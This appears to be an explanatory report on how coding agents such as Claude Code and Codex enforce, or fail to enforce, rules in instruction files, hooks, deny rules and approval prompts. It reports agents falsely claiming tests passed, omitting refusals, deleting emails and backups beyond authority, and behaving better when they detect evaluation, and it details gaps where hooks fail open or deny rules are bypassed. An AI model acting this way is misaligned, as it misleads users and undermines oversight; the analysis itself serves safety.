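Instead of counting, a user might ask the agent, "Will you ever run npm publish?" and get a firm no. That answer is evidence of enforcement only if it is more likely when a deny rule exists. The model generates the answer from its training and the text in its context, which includes the line in CLAUDE.md and the instruction to follow the file exactly. That text doesn't include the harness's permission checks unless something adds them. The model would probably give the same firm no with or without a deny rule, so the answer doesn't change the odds that one exists.

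The agent's answer is also a weak guide to its future behaviour, because it comes from the same model whose compliance is in doubt. The promise becomes part of the context and may make a breach less likely, but it is only another advisory sentence. It is more helpful if the agent opens the settings file and quotes a deny rule, because the evidence is then the file, which the user can also read.

Agents' reports on finished work have similar weaknesses. In the contribution-rules study, some agents wrote "all tests pass" although the command log contained no matching test, and some ticked a box declaring that no AI had been involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The finding covers obstacles in general, but a refused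 tool call is one kind, so an agent may have been refused even if its final report mentions no refusals.

An agent that asks for permission can look as if something requires it to wait. Zhang and colleagues recorded 313 runs in which an agent exceeded its authority and asked the user at least one question. In 214 of these (68.4%), the agent asked only after its first unauthorised action. Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority less often, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6% of the others, but the researchers did not vary whether agents asked, so this is only an association.

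An agent's confession also says little about whether a rule is enforced. When Yue asked her email agent whether it remembered her instruction to wait, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". But her question mentioned the instruction, so the reply doesn't show that the instruction was still in the agent's context when it deleted the messages. A model can produce a plausible explanation of a breach without any record of what caused it. The deletions show that nothing outside the model stopped those calls, whatever the agent said afterward.

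### Do better models make enforcement less important?

Advisory rules can be very effective, and for many purposes that is enough. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents went beyond harmless requests, for example by deleting the only backup of a project's passwords while tidying a folder. The researchers ran pairs of tasks that were identical except for a passage stating what the user had authorised. Claude Code exceeded its scope in 17.1% of the paired tasks without the passage and 0.0% with it. The permission checks were switched off, so the difference came from the text alone.

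Newer models may also break fewer rules. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. If that improvement continues, a user might reasonably stop worrying about whether anything enforces a formatting rule or a package manager preference.

The improvement has not been steady, however. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. OpenAI says the later GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz reads this less favourably because he expects such evaluations to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it detects a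 test, its test results overstate how well it behaves in actual use.

These are also a vendor's tests of its own models. Zhang and colleagues, who are independent of the vendors, did not test any GPT-6 model, but they found little sign that ability alone keeps agents within their authority. Across the 24 configurations, the share of tasks completed did not correlate with the share of runs that exceeded authority. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Higher effort lowered the rate by about three points for GPT-5.6 Sol and raised it by about the same amount for Claude Sonnet 5.

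An agent's behavior can depend more on the product that runs the model than on the model itself. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its scope in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent product. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which asks before it continues. A developer whose CLAUDE.md file has been consistently obeyed in one product can't assume that it will be in another.

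Compliance may not last through a model upgrade either. In the contribution-rules study, Codex ran the required checks far more often with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.3-Codex. An upgrade could also reduce compliance, even with the same instruction file.

As models become more obedient, breaches become rarer, but each occasion without a breach is also weaker evidence that a control exists. This is a problem when nobody can undo the action. At 99.9% obedience, an agent that handles 1,000 releases still has a 63% chance of at least one unauthorised publication, and its user may have seen hundreds of compliant releases before the first breach.

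## What do approval prompts and block messages reveal?

A user can learn more from a single refusal to publish a package than from hundreds of compliant releases, because the refusal shows that something prevented the action. The user still has to work out what prevented it, since the model, the harness, an automated reviewer and an outside service can all keep a package off the registry but don't offer the same protection next time.

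### Four refusals of the same command

Suppose a developer has the rule "never run npm publish" in CLAUDE.md and asks Claude Code for a release, but the package never reaches the registry. There are four likely explanations.

| What happened | Who receives the message | Does it name the rule and its source? | What the user could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declined | The user, in an ordinary reply | It can quote the rule and name CLAUDE.md | Something would have stopped the command anyway |
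| The harness denied the call | The model, usually with a record in the transcript | Sometimes the rule, sometimes only the tool | A permanent rule forbids the command |
| An automated reviewer denied the call | The model, and usually the user through a notification | Usually the name of one of the reviewer's own rules | The reviewer will block the command every time |
| An outside service returned an error | The model, as the command's output, usually with a record in the transcript | Only the service's own reason, if it gives one | The agent's settings stopped the command |

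A refusal by the model itself can include the clearest explanation of the four kinds of refusal, because the model has read the rule and can quote it. But it is also the only kind that can happen without any control outside the model.

Some replies cite a control instead of a written rule. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) asked ChatGPT to send an email that imitated a common attack with the words "Ignore all previous instructions". ChatGPT refused and cited "OpenAI's safety checks". The researchers think an AI guardrail caused the refusal, but they couldn't inspect OpenAI's software to confirm it. A user can't tell from the reply alone whether a separate check blocked the email or the model itself declined and gave safety checks as the reason.

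When the harness denies a call, the message may not identify the rule responsible. Anthropic gives an example from its desktop agent Claude Cowork: "Permission to use mcp__workspace__bash has been denied." An organisation's deny rule on `Bash` can cause this, because Claude Code also applies that rule to Cowork's own shell tool. The message uses Cowork's name for the tool, which doesn't appear in the rule, and doesn't mention the settings file. By contrast, if a rule stops Claude from reading an artifact (a page it has published on Anthropic's site), the denial names the rule.

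Whoever writes a hook decides how much to explain in its message. Anthropic's sample hook for protected files outputs the word "Blocked", the file's path and the pattern the path matched, such as `.env`. Claude Code passes this text to the model as feedback. Another hook could block the same edit without giving a reason.

The harness can also deny a call that no rule forbids. In dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses nearly every call that would otherwise need the user's approval. Recent versions also start scripted runs in Manual mode. Nobody is present to answer prompts during these runs, so Anthropic warns that calls needing approval will fail unless the user has arranged it in advance. A developer whose `npm publish` fails in such a run could easily think the line in CLAUDE.md blocked it. In an interactive session, the same command might only produce a prompt, which a colleague could approve.

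Denials by the automated reviewer have their own format, which Anthropic illustrates with "bash denied by auto mode · [Data Exfiltration] · /permissions". The brackets contain the name of the classifier's rule, and `/permissions` opens a dialog where the user can review the denial. The model receives the denial as the result of its tool call. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it comes with an instruction to look for a safer way to proceed and not to work around the block.

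The format of a block message doesn't show how firm the rule is. The built-in data exfiltration rule is hard, so the user can't override it by giving permission in the chat. A block marked "[Production Deploy]" looks the same, but that rule is soft, and the classifier can allow a production deploy if the user's message specifically describes it.

The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, so the developer might see `npm publish` blocked and conclude that Claude Code enforces the file. In Manual mode, whoever answered the prompt would decide whether the command runs.

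Claude Code shows "Not run · auto mode's check had no usable answer" when it blocks a call because the classifier returned no usable verdict. If the cause is that a separate safety check rejected the classifier's request, or that Claude Code couldn't parse the classifier's response, the user gets no notification and the call doesn't appear in the list of denials. A developer whose publish command is blocked this way may think publishing is banned, although the same call might succeed on another attempt.

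An action can break the rules without being denied. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites a branch's history. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, so some denials concern harmless actions. These tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. Claude Code now uses Sonnet 5 by default, so the current rates may differ.

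Errors from outside services are the easiest to misread. A package registry rejects an upload if the developer isn't logged in, which can look like protection against publishing. But once the developer logs in for some other reason, the agent's next attempt may succeed. Main-branch protection on a code host is a real control, and it applies whichever agent or permission mode the developer uses. Other errors are unrelated to the requested action. Claude Code depends on an online service for the model's responses, and Anthropic traces most of Claude Code's runtime errors to that service.

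The user may not see the original message in any of these cases. The model usually receives it first and may report only that it "couldn't publish the package", which could mean a deny rule, a classifier block or an expired login. To find the cause, the user has to open the transcript and read the original message under the tool call.

### What an approval prompt contains

Anthropic's example of an approval prompt in Manual mode has the heading "Bash command", a tip about auto mode, a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and the line "This command requires ...". The question "Do you want to proceed?" and four possible answers appear below.

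| Answer | Effect on this call | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The command runs | None |
| Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test * | The command runs | Claude Code saves an allow rule for matching commands, which applies in future sessions throughout the repository |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The command runs | The classifier reviews most later commands in place of the user |
| No | The command does not run | Claude Code saves no rule |

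Users can easily miss how the answers to an approval prompt differ. "No" applies only to the current call, so a developer who refuses `npm publish` once hasn't blocked it for the future. "Don't ask again" usually persists across sessions for a shell command, but lasts only until the end of the session for a file edit. If the user chooses it for a chain of commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five.

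In Claude Code, users can attach a comment to "Yes" or "No". If they comment on a "No", the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working, whereas a refusal without a comment normally ends the turn. If they comment on a "Yes", Claude Code runs the command before sending the comment. A user who approves a release script and adds "but don't publish anything" has therefore set a condition that the model receives only after the script has finished.

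The prompt "This command requires approval" doesn't include a reason. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks about most shell commands, so a prompt for `npm publish` will normally appear whether or not CLAUDE.md mentions publishing. A developer who adds a rule about publishing to CLAUDE.md and then sees the prompt might think the rule caused it. If they switch to auto mode, the prompt will probably disappear, even though CLAUDE.md hasn't changed.

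If an approval prompt offers "switch to auto mode" as an answer, this suggests that the prompt came from the current mode. Claude Code omits the option when an ask rule or a hook forced the prompt, because the prompt would still appear in auto mode. But it also omits the option when auto mode isn't available and from all prompts for PowerShell commands, so a missing option doesn't identify the cause.

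Some prompts do give a reason. If the agent tries to delete the user's home directory, for example, the prompt describes the command as a "Dangerous rm operation on critical path". In auto mode, this prompt has a two-minute countdown in the terminal, and Claude Code denies the command if the user doesn't answer in time. A user who was away may return to find the command denied, even though no person rejected it and none of their own rules required the denial.

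Other reasons show who set the requirement. Anthropic documents the text "Your organization requires approval for this tool", which goes to programs with Claude Code built in. Users of those programs see it only if the developers chose to display it.

The short description in the prompt may be misleading, because the acting model writes it as part of the tool call. Anthropic removes such descriptions before the classifier sees the call, so that the model can't use them to cause a bad decision. A person answering the prompt still sees the description, directly above the command. "Prepare the release" could be an honest summary of a command that also publishes the package, but the person would learn about the publishing only by reading the command.

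### When no message appears

A deny rule on the whole `Bash` tool is one of the strictest controls in Claude Code, but it may never produce a block message. The rule removes the shell tool from the model's context, so the model makes no request for Claude Code to block. A new employee whose company has set this rule might notice only that the agent edits files but never runs tests, and mistake this for a limitation of the model.

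Breaking an advisory rule can also produce no message. Suppose the developer has an allow rule for `npm *`, added months ago to avoid prompts about tests. In Manual mode, Claude Code would then run `npm publish` without a prompt. The output would look like that of any other successful command, with no warning about the conflict with CLAUDE.md, because nothing in this setup checks the call against that file. The developer might find out only when a colleague asks about the new version.

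Claude Code records some approvals that happen without a prompt. If a hook answers an approval request on the user's behalf, the transcript shows "Allowed by PermissionRequest hook" where the prompt would have been, so the user can find out later why they weren't asked. Not every product leaves such a visible record.

### Five commercial agents

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested how permission settings worked in practice in five agents: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT in ordinary chat mode, and ChatGPT in agent mode, which controls a remote browser.

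They set up each agent in a clean environment and, if the product let users grant permissions, gave it access to a test Gmail account or a local folder. They then assigned tasks that needed this access, repeated them under each available setting, and revoked the access to see whether the agent could still use the account or folder.

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking even when "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's console, a technical log that few users open, showed the call with the label `approvalRequired: false`. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

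They conclude that a language model sometimes approves actions under this setting without notifying the user. When they asked Claude why it hadn't waited, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. Agents' explanations of their own behaviour are weak evidence, and the log records only that the call needed no approval, not what made that decision. A fixed exception for drafts, which nobody receives until someone sends them, could produce the same entry. A user who relied on the setting's name would still have expected a prompt. The only stricter choice was to block the action.

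Codex made automated review more visible, with an explicit setting that was off by default and that users could change at any time. The setting covered every tool in the session, so a user couldn't have the automated reviewer approve file edits while personally approving network requests. ChatGPT's chat mode, by contrast, asked users to approve every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance.

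ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings to test. It opened Gmail in its remote browser without asking, although the same access required permission in chat mode. Someone who had seen ChatGPT ask before every email action in chat mode could reasonably have expected the same in agent mode. But the prompts applied only in chat mode, and there was no general rule about email across the user's OpenAI account.

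Michael and Roesner found no way within Cowork to revoke a session's permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and still had it when reopened. This contradicted a warning in Cowork's permission request, which indicated that the access would end with the task. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could end the access permanently only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

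All five products are closed-source, so Michael and Roesner could observe what the agents did but not how the software reached its decisions. They warn that the products change quickly and may behave differently between runs, especially when a language model handles permissions. Their results are good evidence that these behaviours occurred, but not of how often they occur.

Both companies have since changed how their products review actions. OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's automated review by early August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode, which uses automated review, would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three subscription plans. The announcement doesn't mention the "Needs approval" setting or withdrawing folder access in Cowork, so it is unclear whether either problem remains.

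### What a 93% approval rate shows

Even a prompt that appears reliably is of little use if people approve it without reading. Anthropic reported, in a single sentence of its account of building auto mode, that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. It later gave 97%. It did not publish the number of users or the period covered for either figure, so the difference may not be a trend.

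A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. A careful developer who refuses those 20 and ten others has an approval rate of 97%. A careless developer who refuses 30 prompts at random has the same rate, but on average refuses fewer than one of the dangerous commands.

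Anthropic argues that many users approve by reflex, noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes, and a user may do so several times before accepting one. Someone who wants the tests to run has no similar reason to reject `npm test`.

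An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had them work on coding tasks in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

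Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fatigue is a likely explanation, and Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts often granted too many permissions. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, testers who clicked through quickly may have been more common among those who reached 50 prompts.

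The testers may also have taken less care than they would at work, because they knew they were in an evaluation and the code wasn't their own. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, since it was preparing to make auto mode the default. Even so, the testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which is too high a rate to dismiss. It shows that a control can be binding in principle while the person operating it stops very little.

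None of these figures measures whether users understand the boundary. A tester could know that refusing would stop the command and still approve it without reading, while another could refuse it in the mistaken belief that Claude Code would remember the answer. Testing comprehension would mean asking people what caused a prompt or denial, whether the same call would get the same response tomorrow, and what would happen in another mode. Anthropic reports only whether testers approved the command, and Michael and Roesner did their walkthrough themselves, without recruiting users.

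Many users have also removed some of the prompts they might have learned from. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used bypassPermissions, a mode that turns off nearly all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions. In those sessions, a deny rule on `npm publish` still blocks the command. But if the developer has only a line in CLAUDE.md telling the model not to publish, and the model does not follow it, the command runs without a prompt.

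## What does the documentation say about where enforcement ends?

Anthropic's documentation says, under "Manage permissions", that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". A sentence in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md can influence the model's choices, but it doesn't change which calls the harness allows. A developer whose only protection against publishing is a line in CLAUDE.md could learn from this section that the line isn't enforced.

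That sentence answers the developer's question, but only for someone already reading about permissions. It also makes the boundary between enforced and advisory rules look simpler than it is. Elsewhere in the documentation, Anthropic describes permission rules that cover less than their names suggest, hooks that let an action through when they fail, and advisory text inside a settings file.

### Where readers meet the distinction

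Anthropic distinguishes between advisory and enforced rules early in its page on CLAUDE.md. Before explaining how to write the file, it calls the file context and recommends a hook for blocking an action "regardless of what Claude decides". An earlier copy of the page also called the file context but didn't recommend hooks. The warning that Claude may not comply strictly appears much further down, in a troubleshooting entry called "Claude isn't following my CLAUDE.md", which most people will probably open only after a rule has failed.

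Anthropic's blog post *Steering Claude Code* (2026), which compares seven ways of giving Claude instructions, has the plainest statement of where enforcement ends. For something that absolutely must not happen, Anthropic writes, "an instruction is the wrong tool". Claude usually obeys instructions, but it can break them under pressure, in a long session, in an unclear situation, or when a file it reads contains a prompt injection. The post names hooks and permissions as the ways to enforce a prohibition.

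Yet the same post says organisations can put "security policies, compliance requirements" into a centrally managed CLAUDE.md, which individual users can't exclude. The CLAUDE.md page adds that organisation-wide instructions therefore "always apply". This means that Claude Code always loads the text, but a security manager could easily think it means that Claude always obeys it. A table on the same page assigns "technical enforcement" to settings and "behavioral guidance" to CLAUDE.md.

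A rule's location also doesn't show whether it is enforced. An administrator can put CLAUDE.md text in the organisation's settings file, `managed-settings.json`, under the `claudeMd` key. Anthropic's sample value includes "Never push directly to main." That instruction is as advisory there as it would be in CLAUDE.md, while a deny rule in the same file is enforced.

Readers of OpenAI's Codex documentation get less help when they write their rules. OpenAI's *Customization* recommends AGENTS.md for rules "you want Codex to follow every time" and describes the file as guidance that "shapes behavior". It then advises pairing the file with infrastructure that enforces the rules, such as pre-commit hooks, linters (programs that check code for errors and style) and type checkers. These tools check code, so none of them would stop Codex from running `npm publish`.

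Codex has controls that can block a command, but *Customization* doesn't list them among its layers, which are AGENTS.md, memories, skills, connections to external tools, and subagents. OpenAI documents these controls, the sandbox and the command rules, on other pages. A developer could follow all the advice about AGENTS.md and never learn that Codex can block a command.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
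|---|---|---|
| How the vendor describes the instruction file | Context, with no guarantee of strict compliance | Guidance that shapes behaviour |
| Where the page about that file mentions enforcement | Near the top, again in a table for large organisations, and under troubleshooting | In two brief recommendations of tools such as pre-commit hooks and linters |
| Possible decisions in a command rule | Allow, ask, deny | Allow, prompt, forbidden |
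| Effect of "allow" | The command runs without a prompt | The command runs without a prompt and outside the sandbox |
| Network access for shell commands | Depends on the sandbox settings, if the user has switched the sandbox on | Off in the default sandbox mode |

Someone who switches products could miss the difference in the fourth row. An allow rule in Claude Code removes the approval prompt, while in Codex, according to OpenAI, it also lets the command run outside the sandbox. Codex also uses "allow" when a rule doesn't specify a decision, so a developer who writes a rule for `npm publish` and leaves out the decision has authorised publishing, unless a stricter rule also matches.

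These products use the word "rule" for both enforced and advisory instructions, sometimes within the same product. Claude Code loads advisory text from a folder called `.claude/rules/`, but it enforces its permission rules. Cursor rules are advisory. When OpenAI describes how its own staff use Codex, "rules" means the command rules in a file named `default.rules`, which block dangerous commands or require approval for them.

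Instruction files also have loading limits, and a rule that isn't loaded isn't even advisory. Codex joins its AGENTS.md files in order, from the project's top folder down to the current one, and stops adding files when they reach a combined limit of 32 KiB by default, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. The files closest to the developer's work come last, so they are the first to be left out. OpenAI says later files "override" earlier ones because they appear later in the prompt. This means the model is likely to give them more weight, not that they cancel earlier rules the way a deny rule defeats an allow rule.

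Claude Code doesn't read AGENTS.md unless a CLAUDE.md file imports or links to it. In a project that has only AGENTS.md, a rule such as "never run npm publish" may influence Codex but never reach Claude Code.

Other vendors have also published warnings. Cursor warned in its 2025 documentation that its ignore file could not stop the agent's terminal and external tools from accessing the files it listed. GitHub stated that agent mode in Copilot Chat did not support content exclusion, a setting that keeps chosen files from Copilot. Google warned that Gemini CLI's setting for excluding particular shell commands was not a security mechanism. All three products also had advisory instruction files. The vendors may have changed these controls since, but in 2025 a user of any of the three products could turn on an exclusion that did not cover everything the agent did.

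### Settings that cover less than their names suggest

Anthropic writes that a deny or ask rule for a shell command covers the form of the command Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". If Claude starts the same program with a command the rule doesn't match, the user's other rules and the permission mode determine what happens.

How well a deny rule protects against a broken instruction depends on why the model is about to break it. A model that overlooks "never run npm publish" will probably write the command in the usual way, and the deny rule will stop it. The rule offers weaker protection if the model tries other ways to finish a release. Rules meant to restrict a command's arguments are even less reliable. Anthropic calls them "fragile", citing a pattern meant to limit downloads to one website.

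File rules have different gaps. A developer can tell Claude Code not to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and keys. The rule covers Claude's file-reading tool, shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading a file, and (on a "best-effort" basis) the search tools, but not every program that might read the file. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for a restriction that applies to all processes.

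Similarly, a rule that limits Claude's fetch tool to certain domains doesn't by itself keep shell commands off the network. The rule also adds those domains to the sandbox's own domain list, but that list applies only to commands that run inside the sandbox. OpenAI documents broader destination rules for Codex, which apply to scripts, programs and the processes they start. Codex users who have turned on network access have to enable a separate feature before these rules restrict traffic.

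Some entries have no effect on the thing their author wanted to protect:

- A `.claudeignore` file does nothing in Claude Code. The name is a reasonable guess, since Git has `.gitignore` and some other agents have ignore files. Anthropic tells users to move the entries into deny rules.
- Claude Code accepts the deny rule `Grep(docs/**)`, but the search tool Grep can still search the `docs` folder. The user has to write `Read(docs/**)`.
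- In a user's personal settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` protects a `secrets` folder inside `~/.claude`. It doesn't protect the `secrets` folder in the project, because a single leading slash refers to the location of the settings.

Each of these looks like an enforced rule to a colleague who reads the configuration. The second and third use the syntax of an enforced rule and are in the right file. Claude Code warns about some mistakes when it starts, such as a deny rule for a tool that doesn't exist, but a valid rule can still protect the wrong folder.

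The same settings file can also give different protection in different versions of Claude Code. For example, a rule that denies reading a path also prevents Claude's Write tool from creating a file there, but only in version 2.1.228 and later.

One surprising exception is that *mods*, extensions that users can install in Claude Code, can sometimes override a deny rule. By default, they can't if the machine has settings managed by an organisation or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login. With neither of these, a mod that handles permission checks can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has blocked. Someone has to install such a mod first, so the exception won't affect most sessions, but it could affect a freelance developer working alone. That developer couldn't learn of it from the sentence "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", which is still true because a mod isn't the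 model.

For external tools, enforcement can depend on what the tool's maker has declared. OpenAI writes that Codex always requires approval for a connected tool's destructive calls when the tool "advertises a destructive annotation". This guarantee does not cover a tool that deletes records but lacks the annotation, although other settings may still trigger an approval prompt.

### Hooks that fail

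Anthropic's guide introduces hooks as a way to get "deterministic control", meaning certain actions always happen instead of depending on the model's choice. Much of the guide supports this. For example, if a hook denies an action, the action is blocked in every permission mode, even bypassPermissions.

The qualification comes later, in the explanation of exit codes. If the script ends with any error code other than 2 and returns no valid decision, the action proceeds on most events. The same happens when a hook relies on a web service that is down or returns an error. Suppose a team's hook asks a company server whether a release is authorised. If the server is unavailable, Claude Code reports an error and `npm publish` continues to the next check.

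A user can reverse this default by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`, but then a missing program can halt all work. Neither choice is right for everyone, but Anthropic's default keeps the agent running, and a user who has read only the introduction would probably expect the opposite.

A hook can also finish normally and still have no effect. If its author puts the denial field in the wrong place in the output, Claude Code ignores it and reports no error unless debugging is on. Tool names in a hook's filter are case-sensitive, so a name with the wrong capitalization doesn't match. A project's settings file can switch off the hooks in a user's personal settings. A hook can also keep Claude from stopping, for instance until the tests pass, but Claude Code overrides it after eight blocks in a row with no tool call in between.

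OpenAI writes that Codex command hooks must be "reviewed and trusted before they run", unless an organisation manages them. This protects developers from malicious scripts in downloaded projects, but it also means that a team's safety hook can be on a new colleague's disk without being in force.

Anthropic's sample hook for protected files stops Claude's Edit and Write tools from changing files such as `.env`. The guide explains that Claude can still change those files with shell commands, that deny rules will block some of those commands, and that a sandbox is the way to limit which files commands can write to. A reader who uses only the sample hook has protected the files from the two tools Claude most often uses to edit them, which is useful but less than "protected files" suggests.

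The recommendations can seem to contradict each other from one page to the next, though each makes sense for the limitation it addresses. The CLAUDE.md page directs readers who want to block an action to hooks. The hooks guide says the filter for choosing which commands trigger a hook is best-effort, and recommends the permission system for "a hard allow or deny". The permissions page says command rules aren't a security boundary, and recommends the sandbox for limits that don't depend on the command's text, or a hook for checks on the full text. A reader who looks up only one recommendation gets a control whose main weakness is described on another page.

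### When careful readers get it wrong

Yan's study of CLAUDE.md files, which found matching controls for about 4–16% of the security rules it retrieved, also illustrates how hard this documentation is to read correctly. On 13 August 2026, Yan finalized the reference table of controls for labelling the rules, based on Anthropic's official pages. On 16 August, after the labelling, Yan rechecked the table against the documentation and found three problems.

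| Setting | What Yan's table had | What the setting does | Effect on the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| `additionalDirectories` | A restriction on which directories tools may touch | Grants access to extra directories | None, because no match relied on it |
| `sandbox.credentials` | No entry | Keeps named credential files and environment variables out of reach of sandboxed commands | None, because no rule in the set fell within its scope |
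| `allowedDomains` | A list that limits network access | Blocks nothing by itself | No label changed, because Yan counted a match only where the rule called for the restrictive setting |

The first error is the most serious in practice. Listing the project's `src` folder under `additionalDirectories` does not confine the agent to that folder, and listing a folder outside the project gives the agent more access than it had before.

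The third is easier to understand, since a list of allowed domains sounds like a prohibition on all the others. It prohibits them only if the user also sets `strictAllowlist` or an administrator locks the list down. Otherwise, the list mainly determines which sites need no further decision. According to Anthropic, when a sandboxed command tries to reach an unlisted site, Claude Code asks the user. In auto mode, Claude names the site in its request and the classifier reviews it.

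Yan disclosed the errors by publishing the original table with a record of the audit. Yan also read every security rule that mentioned credentials, and 39 others with similar wording, to test whether the missing credentials setting mattered. However, the paper's limitations section mentions the imprecise entry and the missing one but omits the entry that was backwards. Yan acknowledges that the audit can't prove the table is complete.

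This is one table in one study, so it can't show how often developers in general make such errors. But Yan had good reason to read closely, worked from the official pages, and only had to describe the controls, not configure them for a real project. Most developers will spend less time on the question, though they can also try a setting and see what happens, which Yan's method didn't include.

### What second-hand guides add and leave out

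Developers who don't read the official pages may learn what is enforced from community guides, which are shorter and more direct. *Hooks for the non-negotiables*, a typical example, calls CLAUDE.md advisory and says that Claude follows it "about 80% of the time", while hooks run "every time, no exceptions".

The guide cites no study, model or set of rules for the 80% figure, which it describes as a number that "floats around the team and community guides". The figure could be about right as an average, since Huang and colleagues measured a somewhat higher one for one Claude model and Voria et al. measured a much lower one for Claude Code. But the study of AI contribution rules found that no single percentage fits every rule. A developer who applies 80% to "never run npm publish" can't know whether the true figure for that rule is far lower or very close to 100%.

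Readers may still benefit from the figure, because they learn not to rely on CLAUDE.md for anything critical. The phrase "every time, no exceptions" is riskier, because it encourages them to stop checking. Anthropic is more precise in its blog post. Claude Code triggers all hooks deterministically, but two types, prompt and agent hooks, use Claude's judgement to make decisions. A script can also fail every time it runs.

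The guide's sample configuration for running a code checker after each edit lacks the inner list and the `type` field that Anthropic's examples contain, so a reader who pastes it into a settings file may end up with no working hook. The guide also contradicts the slogan at the top of its page by warning that "hooks that fail silently are dangerous", and it sensibly recommends adding one hook at a time and logging what it does.

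Another community guide, *Pitfalls*, makes silent failure its main theme. Its first warning is about exit code 1, which signals an error by Unix convention. A developer might well use it to reject a dangerous command, but Claude Code treats it as a failed hook and continues. Anthropic's documentation confirms this default. Claude Code normally displays a notice in the transcript that the hook failed without blocking, so "silent" is a slight overstatement here, though it does fit the misplaced output field, which produces no notice.

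Aident's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?* relays a bug report of a case with more damage. The project's path contained a space and wasn't in quotation marks, so eleven hooks failed to start and missed 6,865 invocations in one session. Aident warns that in such a case the hook can still appear in Claude Code's list of hooks, and the script can work when the developer runs it by hand. This is a company blog's account of one user's session, so it shows at most that the failure can happen, not how often.

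These guides are most useful for practical failures that the official pages mention only briefly. They are least reliable when they reduce the whole subject to two categories, CLAUDE.md, which might fail, and hooks, which supposedly can't.

### Would a clearer explanation be enough?

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI moved their warnings to more prominent places, readers might still misunderstand which rules are enforced. No study mentioned so far has tested what developers believe after reading these pages. Researchers have examined this question for two older browser features whose names also overstated what they did.

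Private browsing keeps a browser from storing history and cookies on the user's device after the session, but it doesn't hide the user from websites, employers or internet providers. In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested whether browsers' own explanations made this clear. Each of 460 online participants saw one of 13 explanations: the desktop or mobile version from one of six popular browsers, or a control text. They then answered questions about what would happen in 20 browsing scenarios.

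The browsers' explanations did not correct most of the misconceptions the researchers tested. Participants still believed that private browsing would prevent location tracking, advertisements, viruses, and tracking by websites and network providers. Some explanations made participants more likely to make certain mistakes, including about tracking by employers and governments. Participants had just read the text and had only to answer questions about it, so inattention in daily life can't explain the result.

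Private browsing resembles a permission rule with partial coverage. It enforces some protections, but people assume it covers more than it does. "Do Not Track" is closer to an advisory rule. When a user switched it on, the browser sent websites a request not to track them, and the websites could ignore it. The setting appeared next to controls that the browser itself enforced.

*Privacy and Modern Advertising* (Hoofnagle, Urban and Li, 2012) reports a telephone survey of 1,203 adult American internet users about Do Not Track. Most (87%) had never heard of it. Asked what they would most want such an option to do, 60% chose preventing websites from collecting information about them. Do Not Track could not do that, because it sent a request that websites were free to ignore. The survey measured what people wanted the setting to do, which may differ from what they believed it did.

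The comparison with coding agents has limits. Wu and colleagues tested short notices on members of the public, whereas a developer may read several pages of documentation, including the exact patterns a rule matches. Developers also see refusals and error messages, while a person browsing privately gets no sign that an employer can still monitor the connection. But the boundary of enforcement in a coding agent is much more complicated, and it changes with the version, the permission mode and the type of login. The browser studies give a reason to doubt that a better-placed warning would be enough. They don't measure how many developers misunderstand their settings now, or how many still would after reading such a warning.

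## What have users learned when agents broke written rules?

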